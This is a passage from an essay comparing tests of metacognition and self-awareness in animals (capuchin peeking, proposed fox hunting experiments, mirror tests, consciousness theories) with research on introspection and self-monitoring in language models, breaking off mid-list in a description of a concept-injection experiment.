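| Right cup, contents out of view | 50% | 47% | 36% |
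| Right cup after a peek that could supply what was missing | 58% | 52% | 38% |
| Right cup after a peek that couldn't | 48% | 46% | 34% |

Useful peeks were slightly more common in every experiment, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Each monkey had only one session of each kind with the contents out of view, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect, though probably not a large one. The apes in the tube task did nearly twice as well when they looked as when they didn't, while the capuchins seem to have gained very little from looking.

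Jordan and colleagues conclude that capuchins can detect a gap in their knowledge, or at least feel uncertain, without registering what would fill it. They also argue that the third experiment rules out the food rule. When all four cups held food, the monkeys had nothing to find, yet they kept peeking. They also seemed to look from above more often, although only a look from below could show them food. This preference is weaker evidence than it seems, because the monkeys also preferred to stand up in the first experiment, and standing may just be how these capuchins look at things.

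Most of the results fit a simpler rule, that the monkeys peek at cups they can't see into. In the first and third experiments, the cups or covers looked different when information was missing, so the monkeys could have responded to that difference. The second experiment comes closest to separating appearance from knowledge, because the cups were always opaque and only the monkeys' view of the filling varied. In that experiment, the monkeys peeked about as often when they had watched all of the filling as when they had watched none of it. They may have found four pieces of food in three cups too much to remember, in which case they had good reason to check. But the current evidence that capuchins peek because they lack information is weaker than Jordan and colleagues suggest. The apes that looked for tools behind an identical barrier provide better evidence.

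Other monkeys have chosen well between sources of information. Marsh describes an experiment in which baboons could see either of two pictures again, and asked for the one that was harder to identify. In another, rhesus macaques uncovered a picture by removing its cover piece by piece. When a single piece of the cover hid everything they needed, they kept removing pieces until that one was gone.

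Even if the capuchins had looked from the right direction, that would not have settled whether they monitor their own perceptions. A monkey that wanted to know about the lids would look from above, and one that wanted to know about the food would look from below. Choosing the right look shows that the monkey is trying to find out something specific, but that can be a fact about the cups rather than about its own perceptions. If anything, a bare feeling of uncertainty would be more likely to produce peeking in no particular direction.

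### What hunting animals do

Most of the evidence comes from primates. The few results from other animals are weaker: Roberts, McMillan and colleagues (2012), in *Information Seeking in Animals*, report that pigeons, rats and dogs do not readily look before choosing, as primates do. These animals did prefer a signal that showed where the reward was to one that didn't, but Roberts and colleagues suspect this was *sign-tracking*, in which an animal is drawn to a signal because food has followed it before. Marsh reports that dogs also preferred a person who showed them where food was to one who didn't, and sign-tracking might explain this too.

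The tube task may suit these animals badly. Hataji and Goto point out that it works only if the subject watches a human hand and understands what the hand has done. A hunter has more practice at following fleeing prey than at watching hands. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes a preliminary test of information seeking in an Arctic fox, but one fox is too few to support conclusions about foxes in general.

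### Five changes to a hunt

A better test would start from what a fox already does. The pen could have six shallow trays set in the ground and a low mound from which a fox can see into all of them. A furry lure on a cord runs across the pen and drops into one of the trays, and the fox gets a piece of meat if it catches the lure. The experimenter can block the fox's view with a shutter at any time, and records where the fox looks, how often it climbs the mound, and how long it keeps searching.

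Five kinds of fox might behave alike on an ordinary hunt. A fox under feedback control acts only on what it currently senses, perhaps with a fixed search when it loses the signal. A fox with memory-driven switching also has a stored location and a memory trace that fades. A fox with first-order uncertainty assigns each tray a probability of holding the lure, but treats every look as equally reliable. A fox with procedural metacognition also has a signal of how well it is looking or remembering. A fox capable of explicit self-attribution can represent itself as not seeing or knowing where the lure is.

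In this test, a fox watches a lure drop into a tray, and a shutter then closes for two seconds. When it opens, a board stands either in front of the tray or just beside it. If the board is beside the tray, the fox can see that the tray is empty, because the lure has gone through a trapdoor. Both cases include a board, and the fox's last sighting of the lure, its memory and the time since the sighting are the same. A fox that responds only to no longer seeing the lure, or only to its memory, should search near the tray for the same length of time in both cases. A fox that takes account of what it has seen should look behind the board when the tray is hidden, but search elsewhere when the tray is visibly empty.

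The experimenter can make a fox's sight less reliable without changing the scene by briefly dazzling it. The test takes place in dim light, after the fox's eyes have adjusted. The fox sees the lure drop out of sight among the trays, and the shutter closes. On half the trials, a bright but harmless lamp then shines in the start box for a few seconds, which briefly weakens the fox's vision in the dark. On the other trials, the same lamp shines while the fox's eyes are shaded. When the shutter opens, the trays would look the same as always to an eye adjusted to the dim light. A dazzled fox that trusts its eyes as much as usual will glance at a tray, see no lure and move on, whereas one that registers how badly it is seeing should look again or wait.

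Even with this change, a fox might look twice without monitoring its own perceptions. If it is dazzled, the tray may look dark, and it may look again because it takes the tray to be a dark place. An experiment on chimpanzees by O'Madagain and colleagues, described by Subias and colleagues, raises a similar difficulty. The chimpanzees chose the larger of two rewards in boxes. The experimenters then turned the boxes so that lenses in the windows made the sizes look different. When the new view conflicted with their choice, the chimpanzees peeked in from the top before choosing again. They may have doubted one of their views, or they may have been unsure only about the size of the rewards.

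Bats would suit this kind of test in one respect, because they find prey by calling and listening for echoes, so a microphone could count every "look". If an experimenter lightly plugged a bat's ears and it called more often before striking, it might be allowing for its poorer hearing. But the extra calls could also be a reflex, much as people raise their voices in a noisy room without deciding to. The experimenter would need to check whether the bat called more only when an echo could change its choice.

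Another test disturbs the fox's memory of where the lure went. After the lure drops into a tray, the shutter stays closed for 20 seconds. On half the trials the fox waits quietly, and on the others a keeper distracts it with a game. The experimenter first has to confirm that the game weakens the memory, by checking that it makes the fox choose the wrong tray more often. If the fox's behaviour depended only on the time since it last saw the lure, it would behave the same way with or without the game. If it depended on the strength of the memory trace, the game would make the fox give up sooner. But if the fox was less sure of the tray, or registered that it remembered badly, it should go up the mound to look more often.

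The fox can first learn a new way of looking in a different pen, with no lure or food, where pressing a pedal raises a flap for two seconds. Later it finds the same pedal at the hunting ground, with flaps over the trays. The test is whether it presses more on the very first hunts in which it missed where the lure went. A habit of hunting with pedals could not explain this, because the fox would not yet have one. *Chimpanzees show some evidence of selectively acquiring information by using tools* describes a related test in which chimpanzees could use a tool to inspect hidden places but had to hand it back before choosing, so the tool could give them information but not the food.

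*A choice before the hunt.* The fox sees either the lure's whole run or only the start of it, then waits in a box with no view of the pen. One door leads straight to the trays, and the other leads to the mound, which lets the fox see where the lure is but delays its hunt. The fox chooses before it starts hunting, like the monkeys that had to choose in advance in the opt-out tests, so neither response competition nor cues from its own hesitation can explain its choice.

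In the table, cells with the same letter in a row predict the same result, so that result cannot tell those accounts apart.

| | Feedback control | Memory-driven switching | First-order uncertainty | Procedural metacognition | Explicit self-attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered or empty tray | A: same search in both cases | A: same search in both cases | B: looks behind the board, leaves the empty tray | B: looks behind the board, leaves the empty tray | B: looks behind the board, leaves the empty tray |
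| Dazzled eyes | A: no extra looks | A: no extra looks | A: no extra looks (B if the tray seems dark) | B: looks again or waits | B: looks again or waits |
| Disturbed memory, same delay | A: no change | B: gives up sooner (A if it only times the delay) | C: climbs the mound more | C: climbs the mound more | C: climbs the mound more |
| New pedal, first hunts | A: presses don't depend on what it saw | A: presses don't depend on what it saw | B: presses more if it missed the lure's run | B: presses more if it missed the lure's run | B: presses more if it missed the lure's run |
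| Choice before the hunt | A: choice doesn't depend on what it saw | B: takes the mound door more after a partial view | B: takes the mound door more after a partial view | B: takes the mound door more after a partial view | B: takes the mound door more after a partial view |

Memory-driven switching leads to the same prediction as the last row because a fox with a weak memory trace would have little reason to take the door to the trays, and so would take the other door. Only the condition in which the fox's eyes are dazzled distinguishes first-order uncertainty from procedural metacognition, and nothing in the table distinguishes procedural metacognition from explicit self-attribution.

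Combining two of the changes might separate the last two explanations. Suppose a fox has been dazzled by the lamp several times, but never before a hunt. Now the lamp comes on while it waits in the box, and it has to choose a door before it has tried to see anything, so a feeling that arises from seeing poorly can't guide it. If it chose the mound the first time, it might be anticipating that it would see badly, though it could still have learned in a general way that things are hard to find after the lamp.

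### Why it takes more than one test

One successful test cannot distinguish between accounts with the same letter. A rough calculation shows how much a second test can help. It assumes that the five accounts start out equally likely, at 20% each, and that foxes vary enough to behave as the true account predicts only 80% of the time.

If the fox passes the test with the covered and empty trays, the three accounts that predicted this rise to 29% each, and the other two, pure feedback and pure memory, fall to 7% each. This is reasonable evidence against those two, but it does not show that the fox monitors its own seeing. If the fox then looks again when dazzled, procedural metacognition and explicit self-attribution rise to 42% each, and first-order uncertainty falls to 11%. If it makes no extra looks when dazzled, first-order uncertainty rises to 50%.

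These figures assume that the dazzling test has no loophole and that the five accounts are the only ones. A fox might also use a different trick in each test, a risk that Subias and colleagues raise about combining methods. It could avoid dark trays after the lamp, go by its own restlessness after the keeper's game, and press the pedal because it likes pressing it. Each trick would explain one row, so a critic would need a separate trick for each of the five, and each would have to work on first encounters, before the fox had learned that it was rewarded. Subias and colleagues suggest mixing tasks within a session, which would make it harder for an animal to develop a separate routine for each.

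The predictions must also be specific enough to be proved wrong. Subias and colleagues recommend building computer models of the rival accounts and comparing the models' predictions across tasks with what animals do. Basile, Schroeder and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of seven hypotheses for metamemory performance in rhesus monkeys*, took a similar approach to memory monitoring and rival explanations. The models would have to specify in advance how many extra looks the fox should take when dazzled and how much sooner it should stop searching when the trace is fading.

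Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes, because a fox that ignores the pedal may not have understood that it works in the new pen, and a fox that never climbs the mound may dislike being exposed. In the three-tube version of the tube task, three of the 11 chimpanzees never looked into a tube, though other chimpanzees looked regularly. The experimenter therefore has to put the same foxes through all five changes and examine each fox's results separately. An average over ten foxes could show the full pattern in the last two columns even if no single fox did.

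## What reflective self-awareness requires beyond metacognition

A fox that passed all five tests with the lure and trays would provide good evidence of what Proust calls procedural metacognition. For reflective self-awareness, it would also have to be aware of its mental states as its own and be able to think about them. This adds four requirements:

1. It represents the state it is monitoring as a mental state, such as a case of seeing.
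2. It attributes that state to itself.
3. It can use this information in general reasoning, not only to steer its next look.
4. It can recognise that the state may be mistaken.

The fox could fail any one of these while meeting all the ones before it.

After the fox gets a poor look into the gap under the log, a signal in its brain might make it look again. The signal can do this even if the fox doesn't know what it represents, just as hunger makes a baby cry for milk before the baby knows anything about nutrition. Shea and Heyes (2009), in *Metamemory as evidence of animal consciousness*, accept a similar point about monkeys. They think Hampton's memory test showed that a monkey had an internal state representing that it remembered a picture. But they add that a memory might only drive the monkey's choices, without the monkey understanding it as a memory. To show that the monkey had this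 understanding, experimenters would need more demanding tests, like those for whether animals understand other minds.

DeGrazia doubts that an animal can consciously recall an experience without recognising the recollection as a memory. He argues that if a gorilla remembers a thrashing but doesn't take this to be about its own past, the memory is useless. But it seems the memory could still be useful by making the gorilla keep away from its attacker.

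A fox that represented a failure of seeing might still not represent it as *its* failure. The fox monitors only one pair of eyes, so its brain may never need to record whose eyes they are. People likewise say "it's raining" without saying where, because they usually mean where they are. The fox's brain would need to record whose eyes they were if a rival fox stood on the far side of the log with a clear view of the vole, and the first fox had to keep the two views apart. In *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, Newen and Montemayor (2025) make keeping such views apart a condition of reflexive self-consciousness, their term for something close to reflective self-awareness. Shea and Heyes, by contrast, use "subject" for whatever has the memory, and don't assume it has any sense of self.

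The fox might represent that it does not see the vole, but be able to use that information only to decide to look again. It could not use it to conclude that the light is too poor for spotting dogs, or that it should hunt by ear instead. Augustine held a roughly similar view of animals. He thought they perceive their own seeing only as far as they need to in order to move.

Shea and Heyes suggest a way to test whether a monkey can use such information more widely. The monkey first learns to decline memory tests after long delays. On occasional trials, the delay is short but the picture appears too briefly for the monkey to remember it well. Rewards on these trials don't depend on the monkey's answer, so it can't learn during the experiment that brief pictures lead to failure. The experimenters could also weaken the memory directly with drugs or electrical stimulation, which the monkey would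 never have encountered in daily life. They could then change the task, for instance by making the monkey choose the picture it had not seen. A monkey that declined sensibly throughout would be using its information flexibly, but that information might be only that the test is likely to go badly.

The last requirement, recognising a possible mistake, is different from being uncertain. A fox that gives the vole a 60% chance of being behind the log has a view about where the vole is, but it need not have one about its own perception. Suppose it sees a brown shape slip out of sight, takes it for a vole, and then finds a leaf. It could replace the vole with a leaf in its picture of the scene and keep no record of having been wrong. It might even reason from the fact that it sees a vole, while assuming that whatever it sees is really there. To recognise a possible mistake, it would have to consider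 both how things looked to it and how they might really be.

### Bodies, groups and life stories

An animal can be aware of itself in ways that have little to do with its perceptions. DeGrazia distinguishes four types of self-awareness. A person could express each type in a sentence containing "I" or "my", whether or not the animal thinks in words.

| Type | What the animal is aware of | What a fox might do |
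|---|---|---|
| Bodily agential | its body as its own and under its control | crawl under the log only where it fits |
| Social | its place in its relationships | give way to a fox that has beaten it before |
| Introspective | its own mental states | notice that it is unsure where the vole went |
| Narrative | its life as something like a story | think of itself as a hunter past its best |

Bodily self-awareness may be very common. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which large bumblebees avoided narrow gaps that smaller bees accepted. When a gap was only just wide enough, a bee angled its body to avoid a collision. To do this, the bee needs information about its own size, but not about how well it is seeing. Social self-awareness doesn't require information about perception either. Vervet monkeys know which members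 of their group are dominant and who is related to whom, and a vervet could know its own rank without representing that it sees anything.

Introspective awareness is the type closest to reflective self-awareness. DeGrazia attributes it to monkeys that skip hard trials, partly because rats in an early experiment failed to learn to do so, which suggests that the monkeys were doing something more advanced. But capuchins also failed to skip hard trials until guessing became less rewarding, so a species' failure may reflect the rewards rather than a lack of ability. DeGrazia also argues that an animal aware of itself as a distinct being with feelings will ordinarily be aware of having those feelings. This would extend introspective awareness to reptiles and perhaps further. The argument assumes a lot, since an animal could know that a leg was its own yet experience pain only as something wrong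 with the leg.

Language would make the first two requirements easier to test. Koko, a gorilla who learned sign language, reportedly signed "RED MAD GORILLA" when angry. If she meant it as a description, she was naming a mental state and attributing it to herself. However, this is an anecdote, and Koko had learned her signs from people who routinely describe their feelings. Nothing a wild fox does at a log provides similar evidence.

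### What the mirror test measures

In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup published the best-known test of self-awareness in animals. The experimenter marks a part of an animal's body that it can see only in a mirror. The animal passes if it touches or tries to remove the mark on its own body only when the mirror is there. Chimpanzees passed, and researchers later reported successes in dolphins, elephants and magpies, though some dispute the controls in these studies.

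Cleaner wrasse are small fish that eat parasites off other fish. *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) reports that 37 of 38 wrasse scraped their throats after seeing in a mirror that they had a brown, parasite-like mark there. None of ten did so when the mark was blue or green. An animal may therefore fail the mirror test simply because it doesn't care about the mark.

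The test shows at least that an animal can connect what it sees in the mirror with its own body. It could do this by matching the movements it feels with the movements it sees. Kohda and colleagues tried to rule this out with photographs, which don't move. Wrasse with experience of mirrors attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves. When the experimenters combined one fish's face with another's body, the wrasse attacked only the pictures with a stranger's face. They also scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a brown mark added. Kohda and colleagues conclude that wrasse have a mental image of their own face, and therefore *private self-awareness*. The psychologist Alain Morin defined this as awareness of things that others can't observe, such as one's emotions and perceptions.

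The photographs are strong evidence for the mental image, but the second step doesn't follow. A wrasse that recognises its own face has a first-order representation of a publicly visible part of its body, which it could have learned by watching the mirror. It doesn't have to represent itself as seeing the face. Kohda and colleagues warn against inferring metacognition from private self-awareness, though they think the reverse inference is sound.

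Newen and Montemayor interpret mirror recognition more generously, as one of two tests of reflexive self-consciousness that don't require language, the other being Hampton's memory test. They point out that babies respond differently to live images of themselves and of other people at four months, but children don't remove a sticker from their own heads after seeing it in a mirror until about 18 months, when they may also become embarrassed. This is a real change in how children deal with themselves, but Newen and Montemayor define reflexive consciousness as involving cognition about an agent's mental states, and a sticker on the forehead isn't a mental state. Embarrassment is better evidence than removing the sticker because it may involve some idea of how one appears to others.

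An animal can also monitor its perceptions or memories without passing the mirror test. Rhesus macaques have provided some of the best evidence of memory monitoring, yet they are among the monkeys that usually fail the test. Kohda and colleagues suggest that these monkeys may fail because they avoid eye contact, as gorillas do. The test is probably even less suitable for foxes, which could fail it and still monitor their perceptions. *In what sense are dogs special?* finds no evidence that dogs, which belong to the same family as foxes, pass the standard test, although they do distinguish their own scent from that of other dogs.

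### The argument from metacognition to consciousness

Some researchers think that monitoring one's own mind shows consciousness, and their argument doesn't depend on mirrors. Comstock describes a version of it that the philosopher Rocco Gennaro has defended. It can be set out in five steps:

1. People who decline a hard test do so by metacognition. They check what they know and find it wanting.
2. People are conscious of what they find.
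3. Some animals decline hard tests in much the same pattern.
4. If animals and people behave alike in this way, the same process probably explains both.
5. So these animals are conscious of what they know and don't know.

J. David Smith and David Washburn supported the second premise in 2005, arguing that feeling uncertain is very personal and that people can easily notice and describe it. But the first premise is doubtful if, as Carruthers and Williams suspect, people notice their uncertainty only after declining. In that case, the consciousness people report is part of how they explain the choice, not part of the process they share with monkeys.

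Comstock supports the link between metacognition and consciousness differently, by making consciousness part of the definition of metacognition. On this view, people can't think about their own thinking without being conscious of who is doing it. Metacognition also always involves some feeling, such as irritation at a word on the tip of the tongue or mild unease about a hard choice. Comstock thinks researchers who speak of unconscious or "implicit" metacognition should call it cognition. This definition fits the ordinary idea of introspection well, but it doesn't make an animal's consciousness easier to establish. Researchers would have to show that a monkey's monitoring was conscious before calling it metacognition, and Comstock thinks that may require better experiments.

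Shea and Heyes question the fourth premise. They argue that similar behaviour is weak evidence unless the same mechanism produces it. Computers keep track of their own memory registers, so simple self-monitoring can't be enough for consciousness. They propose that an animal is probably conscious of a memory if it represents having that memory, and if this representation can arise in many situations and guide many kinds of action. This is close to the third requirement for reflective self-awareness. They admit that they reached this proposal partly by introspection, and that researchers would first have to check in humans that meeting its conditions goes together with reports of consciousness. They also say that flexible availability might be evidence of consciousness on its own, in which case self-monitoring would add no further evidence.

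Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig came unusually close to asking animals whether they see something. They tested monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side of the brain. People with such damage often deny seeing anything in the affected half of their view but can guess where objects are, a condition called *blindsight*. The monkeys could touch targets on their "blind" side with nearly perfect accuracy. But when they could also touch a box that they had learned to touch when there was no target, they chose the box on 92% to 98% of trials with a target on the blind side.

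Rosenthal, in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*, treats the monkeys' use of the box as indirect evidence of conscious seeing. He argues that using it for targets on the blind side shows that their vision there was unconscious, and that not using it for targets on the normal side shows that their vision there was conscious. Shea and Heyes disagree, because the experiment shows only that if monkeys are conscious at all, they have blindsight as people do. Their objection seems right, since monkeys might touch the box in the same way if all their vision were unconscious but much weaker on the blind side. Rosenthal himself points out that a difference in signal strength can look like a difference in consciousness. Touching the box could also mean "there is no target" instead of "I see no target", an ambiguity that the fox's search shares.

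### Feeling without self-monitoring

According to Rosenthal's higher-order-thought theory, an animal consciously sees a vole only if it has a thought that it is seeing one. This thought need not be conscious, and having it is less demanding than metacognition because the animal doesn't have to assess whether its perception is accurate.

Rosenthal thinks many animals have thoughts about their own sensations. A baby has to learn that the sight of its mother's face goes with the sound of her voice, and Rosenthal argues that it must represent the two sensations to link them. A fox would likewise have to link the look of a vole with its squeak. However, the baby could instead link properties of its mother, and the fox could link properties of the vole. Rosenthal replies that they have access to those properties only through their sensations. But perceiving the world through a sensation doesn't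 require representing the sensation, just as reading a letter through glasses doesn't require looking at the glasses.

Even very skilful hunting might not involve conscious sight. In the 1960s, researchers at Cambridge removed the primary visual cortex of a macaque called Helen. After adjusting, she could find her way round obstacles, pick up tiny objects and catch flies in the air. Rosenthal infers from human blindsight that she did this without conscious vision. The inference is plausible, but it extrapolates a long way from humans to macaques. The one known human patient with a comparable total loss can avoid obstacles, but much less fluently than Helen did.

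Carruthers earlier defended a stricter version of the theory in *Why the question of animal consciousness might not matter very much*. On this view, a perception has a subjective feel only if it is available to a faculty that can form thoughts about perceptions. The perception then represents both a red fruit and the fruit's *seeming* red. Even chimpanzees may lack this faculty, so few animals other than humans are likely to have conscious experiences. Carruthers suggested that people believe otherwise because they imagine an animal's perception from the inside, and whatever they imagine this way has a feel. A monkey and a shopper may both choose a fruit because it is red and red fruit is ripe, and the explanation doesn't involve how the red seems to either of them.

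*First-order theories*, which the philosophers Fred Dretske and Michael Tye have defended, imply that consciousness is much more widespread. According to these theories, a perception is conscious when its fine-grained content is available for forming beliefs and making decisions. A fox could then consciously see a log, a vole or an empty patch of grass without representing itself as seeing anything. Even some insects might have conscious experiences.

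Newen and Montemayor separate feeling from self-monitoring in another way. They think the most basic kind of consciousness is an alarm, such as pain or severe thirst, which makes an animal protect its body. Children born without a cerebral cortex still appear to feel comfort and distress. In one experiment, stimulating part of the thalamus, deep in the brain, woke macaques from anaesthesia. They responded to painful stimuli but weren't alert enough for tasks requiring focused attention. This is good evidence that responses to pain don't depend on self-monitoring. Whether the monkeys *felt* pain is harder to establish, because Rosenthal's warning about behaviour applies here too.

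### What follows for how people treat animals

If moral standing depends on sentience, the capacity to feel pain and pleasure, failing a test of self-monitoring is no reason to lower an animal's standing. On a first-order theory, a fox in a snare can suffer even if it cannot assess its own eyesight.

Higher-order theories complicate the matter because they make feeling depend on some awareness of one's own states. Someone who accepted Carruthers's earlier view and thought that only felt pain mattered would have to take very seriously the possibility that foxes lack such awareness. However, Carruthers argues that moral concern for animals can survive either kind of theory, and that people doubt this partly because they can't imagine pain without a conscious feel. Rosenthal argues that even unconscious pain would disrupt an animal's life, and that the animal would want it to stop. This may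 not persuade anyone who cares about suffering *because* of how it feels. But on Rosenthal's theory, a fox could fail every test of metacognition and still have the simpler thoughts that make pain conscious.

Other views emphasize reflective agency. John Locke took a person to be a rational being that is aware of itself as persisting over time and can answer for its actions. Hunting is weak evidence of reflective agency. A fox can search cleverly, change its plan and give up without considering whether its beliefs are true or whether it should want what it wants. Newen and Montemayor argue that an agent has to be aware of a desire as its own before it can compare it with others and decide to resist it. A fox that leaves a vole because it has heard a dog may not be deciding to resist its hunger, because its fear may just be stronger.

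DeGrazia connects each type of self-awareness with different interests. Animals that pursue goals have an interest in being free to act, and highly social animals have an interest in company, which counts strongly against keeping them alone. A creature that thinks of its life as a story loses more by dying early, because it loses the chance to finish what it has begun. DeGrazia thinks this may be the strongest ground for a right to life, and leaves open whether great apes and dolphins have it. Whether an animal thinks of its life as a story therefore matters more for the ethics of killing it painlessly than for the ethics of hurting it. A fox's behaviour at a log gives almost no help in judging whether painless killing is wrong, but death can harm even a fox with no life story if it would otherwise have gone on living well.

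## Judging self-monitoring in AI systems

A computer program can also look twice, search again or give up. Language models are neural networks that have learned to continue text. An *agent* is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as opening files or running searches, and feeds the results back to it as more text. Suppose a user asks an agent to change the port number of a web server. The agent searches the project for "port", finds nothing, and searches for "PORT". It opens a settings file, then another file, then the settings file again. It then asks the user whether the change is for the test server or the live one. Like the fox at the log, the agent seems to have noticed that it was missing something.

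A programmer may have written rules into the surrounding program that tell it to retry a search with different capitalization when it finds nothing, and to reopen a file before editing it in case somebody has changed it. If so, the language model plays no part in these decisions.

The agent may also keep a log of everything it has done, which the program feeds back to the model at every step. A log that ends with "0 results" is a good reason to try another search, both for the model and for anyone else reading it. The log serves the same purpose as the fox's memory trace, except that it doesn't fade. The proposal that animals read their own behaviour instead of their own minds describes this kind of agent almost literally.

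Training can make the same behaviour a habit. Developers can let agents attempt many tasks and strengthen whatever the successful attempts had in common. If agents that reopened a file before editing it made fewer mistakes, the trained agent will tend to reopen files, including ones it has already processed correctly. It will ask clarifying questions if the people who rated its answers liked them. The networks that learned to chase a target round a simulated arena came to wait at an empty wall in much the same way.

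An experimenter can easily test whether a rule or log explains an agent's repeated search by deleting the rule, or editing the log so that the failed search appears to have succeeded, and seeing whether the agent still searches again. A habit is harder to rule out because the experimenter has to change how well the model has processed the file while keeping the task and the log the same.

### What a model's own account is worth

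An experimenter can also ask the agent, but not a fox, why it opened the file again. The agent might answer that it wasn't sure it had read the port number correctly. That answer would be reasonable evidence if it came from a person, but a language model learned to write from human text, which contains many such explanations, so it could give the same answer whatever had happened inside it.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and a description of how it wrote the poem. Gemini's description listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model had no means of doing. The most plausible explanation is that the model was imitating what human writers say about their work.

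Comșa and Shanahan count a report as introspective if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the internal state it describes. They think a model can meet this standard when it reports its own *temperature*. A language model gives a probability to every next *token*, which is a word or piece of a word, and the program picks one at random using these probabilities. The temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. Gemini wrote some text at a low temperature, described the text as consistent and unadventurous, and correctly concluded that its temperature was low.

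In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues object that this is like taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then correctly report a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer. The paper proposes a stricter standard, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. This is close to the privileged access that Hampton looked for in monkeys.

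By this standard, the models' reports of their own temperature failed. The researchers asked four models for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no better than chance at either. This is good evidence that the models were judging the style of the text, but weak evidence about introspection in general, because the temperature affects only the final choice of token and the network has no direct access to the setting.

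Even an accurate report may not depend on the state it describes. A model can correctly call itself a language model because training taught it to write that sentence. Researchers therefore need either a test that requires no report or a way to change the internal state and see whether the report changes with it. The second approach is much easier with a language model than with an animal, because researchers with access to the network can record and alter any number inside it.

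### Games that don't ask for a report

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, adapted the animal opt-out tests. In the Delegate Game, a model and a teammate try to get as many right answers as possible between them. The model sees a difficult question and either answers it or passes it to the teammate, having already seen how the teammate did on similar questions. Ackerman tested each model on all the questions beforehand, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it tended to get wrong.

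Suppose the model and its teammate would each get half of 100 questions right. If the model passes questions to the teammate at random, the team will get about 50 right. If the model can tell exactly which 50 it would get wrong, it can pass only those to the teammate, who will get about 25 of them right, for a total of about 75.

Real models gained much less. Ackerman measured how closely each model's choices followed its earlier right and wrong answers, after allowing for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's topic and length. On this scale, 0 means no link and 1 means a perfect link. Many models scored reliably above 0, and newer ones did better, but none of the 17 scored more than 0.3. The best model scored nearly 0.5 on a more sensitive measure, which used the probabilities a model had given to the possible answers in the first test. These probabilities are a better guide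 to a model's confidence than whether it was right. Only Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's score above what the better player would have achieved alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

The models relied heavily on public cues. Visible features of a question, together with a model's estimate of how likely a college-educated person was to know the answer, often predicted the model's choice at least as well as its own confidence did. Some models passed on questions that needed a numerical answer, although they were better than average at those. The 2026 paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* makes the general point that a model can become more reliable without any self-knowledge, by giving low confidence to questions that look hard.

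Response competition could also explain some of the choices, since a model might answer whenever one of the answers was strongly activated. Ackerman therefore ran a version in which the model chose only whether to answer or delegate, and some models still succeeded. This resembles making a monkey choose before the test appears, but is less strict because the model could still see the question.

The remaining signal could still be about the question, as with the tone-sorting rule that produced both marks of metacognition in the opt-out tests. A model may also have a separate mechanism for familiarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) cites an earlier study of one model, in which the part that registered whether the model had information about a person or thing seemed to work separately from the parts that retrieved the information. A model could use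 such a mechanism to decline questions about obscure people without checking whether its retrieval had worked.

Failures in these games are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's models almost always answered for themselves, even when this lost the team points, and GPT-5 did so most of all. A subject that rarely opts out may still be able to monitor itself, as with the capuchins that declined hard trials only once guessing earned them less.

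In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, a model gets a question from the first test, with a message that its earlier answer was wrong and an instruction to choose a different one. The earlier answer is missing, so the model has to work out what it would have said in order to avoid it. For comparison, Ackerman told the model on other trials that its answer had been lost in transmission and that it should choose again. Many models changed their answers more often when told that they had been wrong, but even the best made only about half the changes they should have. A model could also change more answers by choosing at random, picking implausible options or becoming less consistent. Only three models, all from OpenAI, did well on both sets of questions in a way that none of these could explain.

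Developers can train models to do better at such tasks. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that rewarding models for judging their own accuracy well, and not only for right answers, consistently improved the match between their expressed and actual confidence. Such training makes models more useful, but it also makes their success harder to interpret, because they may have learned which kinds of question they tend to get wrong. A fair test would need kinds of question that the training didn't cover.

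### Whether a model can predict itself better than another model can

If a model has privileged access to itself, it should be able to predict its own behaviour better than an outsider with the same evidence. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training two models on thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both were then asked to predict that model's behaviour in new cases, such as the second character of its answer or whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They had to reply without writing out any reasoning first.

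Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour more accurately than GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, predicted it, by 17 percentage points. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, without telling it about the change, its predictions shifted to match. But GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly only 33% of the time before training in self-prediction and 49% after it. The trained models also failed to predict longer outputs, such as stories.

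A model could predict its own behaviour better than other models can simply because it resembles itself. Identical twins may likewise predict each other's choices better than strangers can, although neither has access to the other's mind. To allow for this, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 models, including near-twins that differed only in the random numbers their training started from. For pairs of sentences, such as one grammatical and one ungrammatical, they recorded which sentence each model gave the higher probability. They also asked the model in words which sentence was better English. If a model's answers drew on its own probabilities, they should have matched those probabilities better than a near-twin's. The researchers found no such advantage. The more alike two models were, the better one's answers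 predicted the other's probabilities, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities about as well as this similarity would predict.

This undermines the simplest reading of Llama's advantage, but it doesn't refute the earlier experiment, because these models weren't trained in self-prediction and the task was different. It also doesn't explain why the predictions changed when the behaviour did. A model could keep its predictions in line with its behaviour by simulating itself, working through the question as if to answer it and then reading off the second character. An outsider can't do this as easily, so the model has a kind of privileged access. But it can simulate an answer without representing its own processing, just as a person can imagine the smell of coffee without thinking about their nose.

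### Detecting an inserted concept

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called *activations*, at each of its many layers. Lindsey altered these directly in several of Anthropic's Claude models. The experiment went like this:

1. Record the activations when the model is about to write about a word such as "bread", and subtract the average for other words. What is left is a pattern for *bread*.
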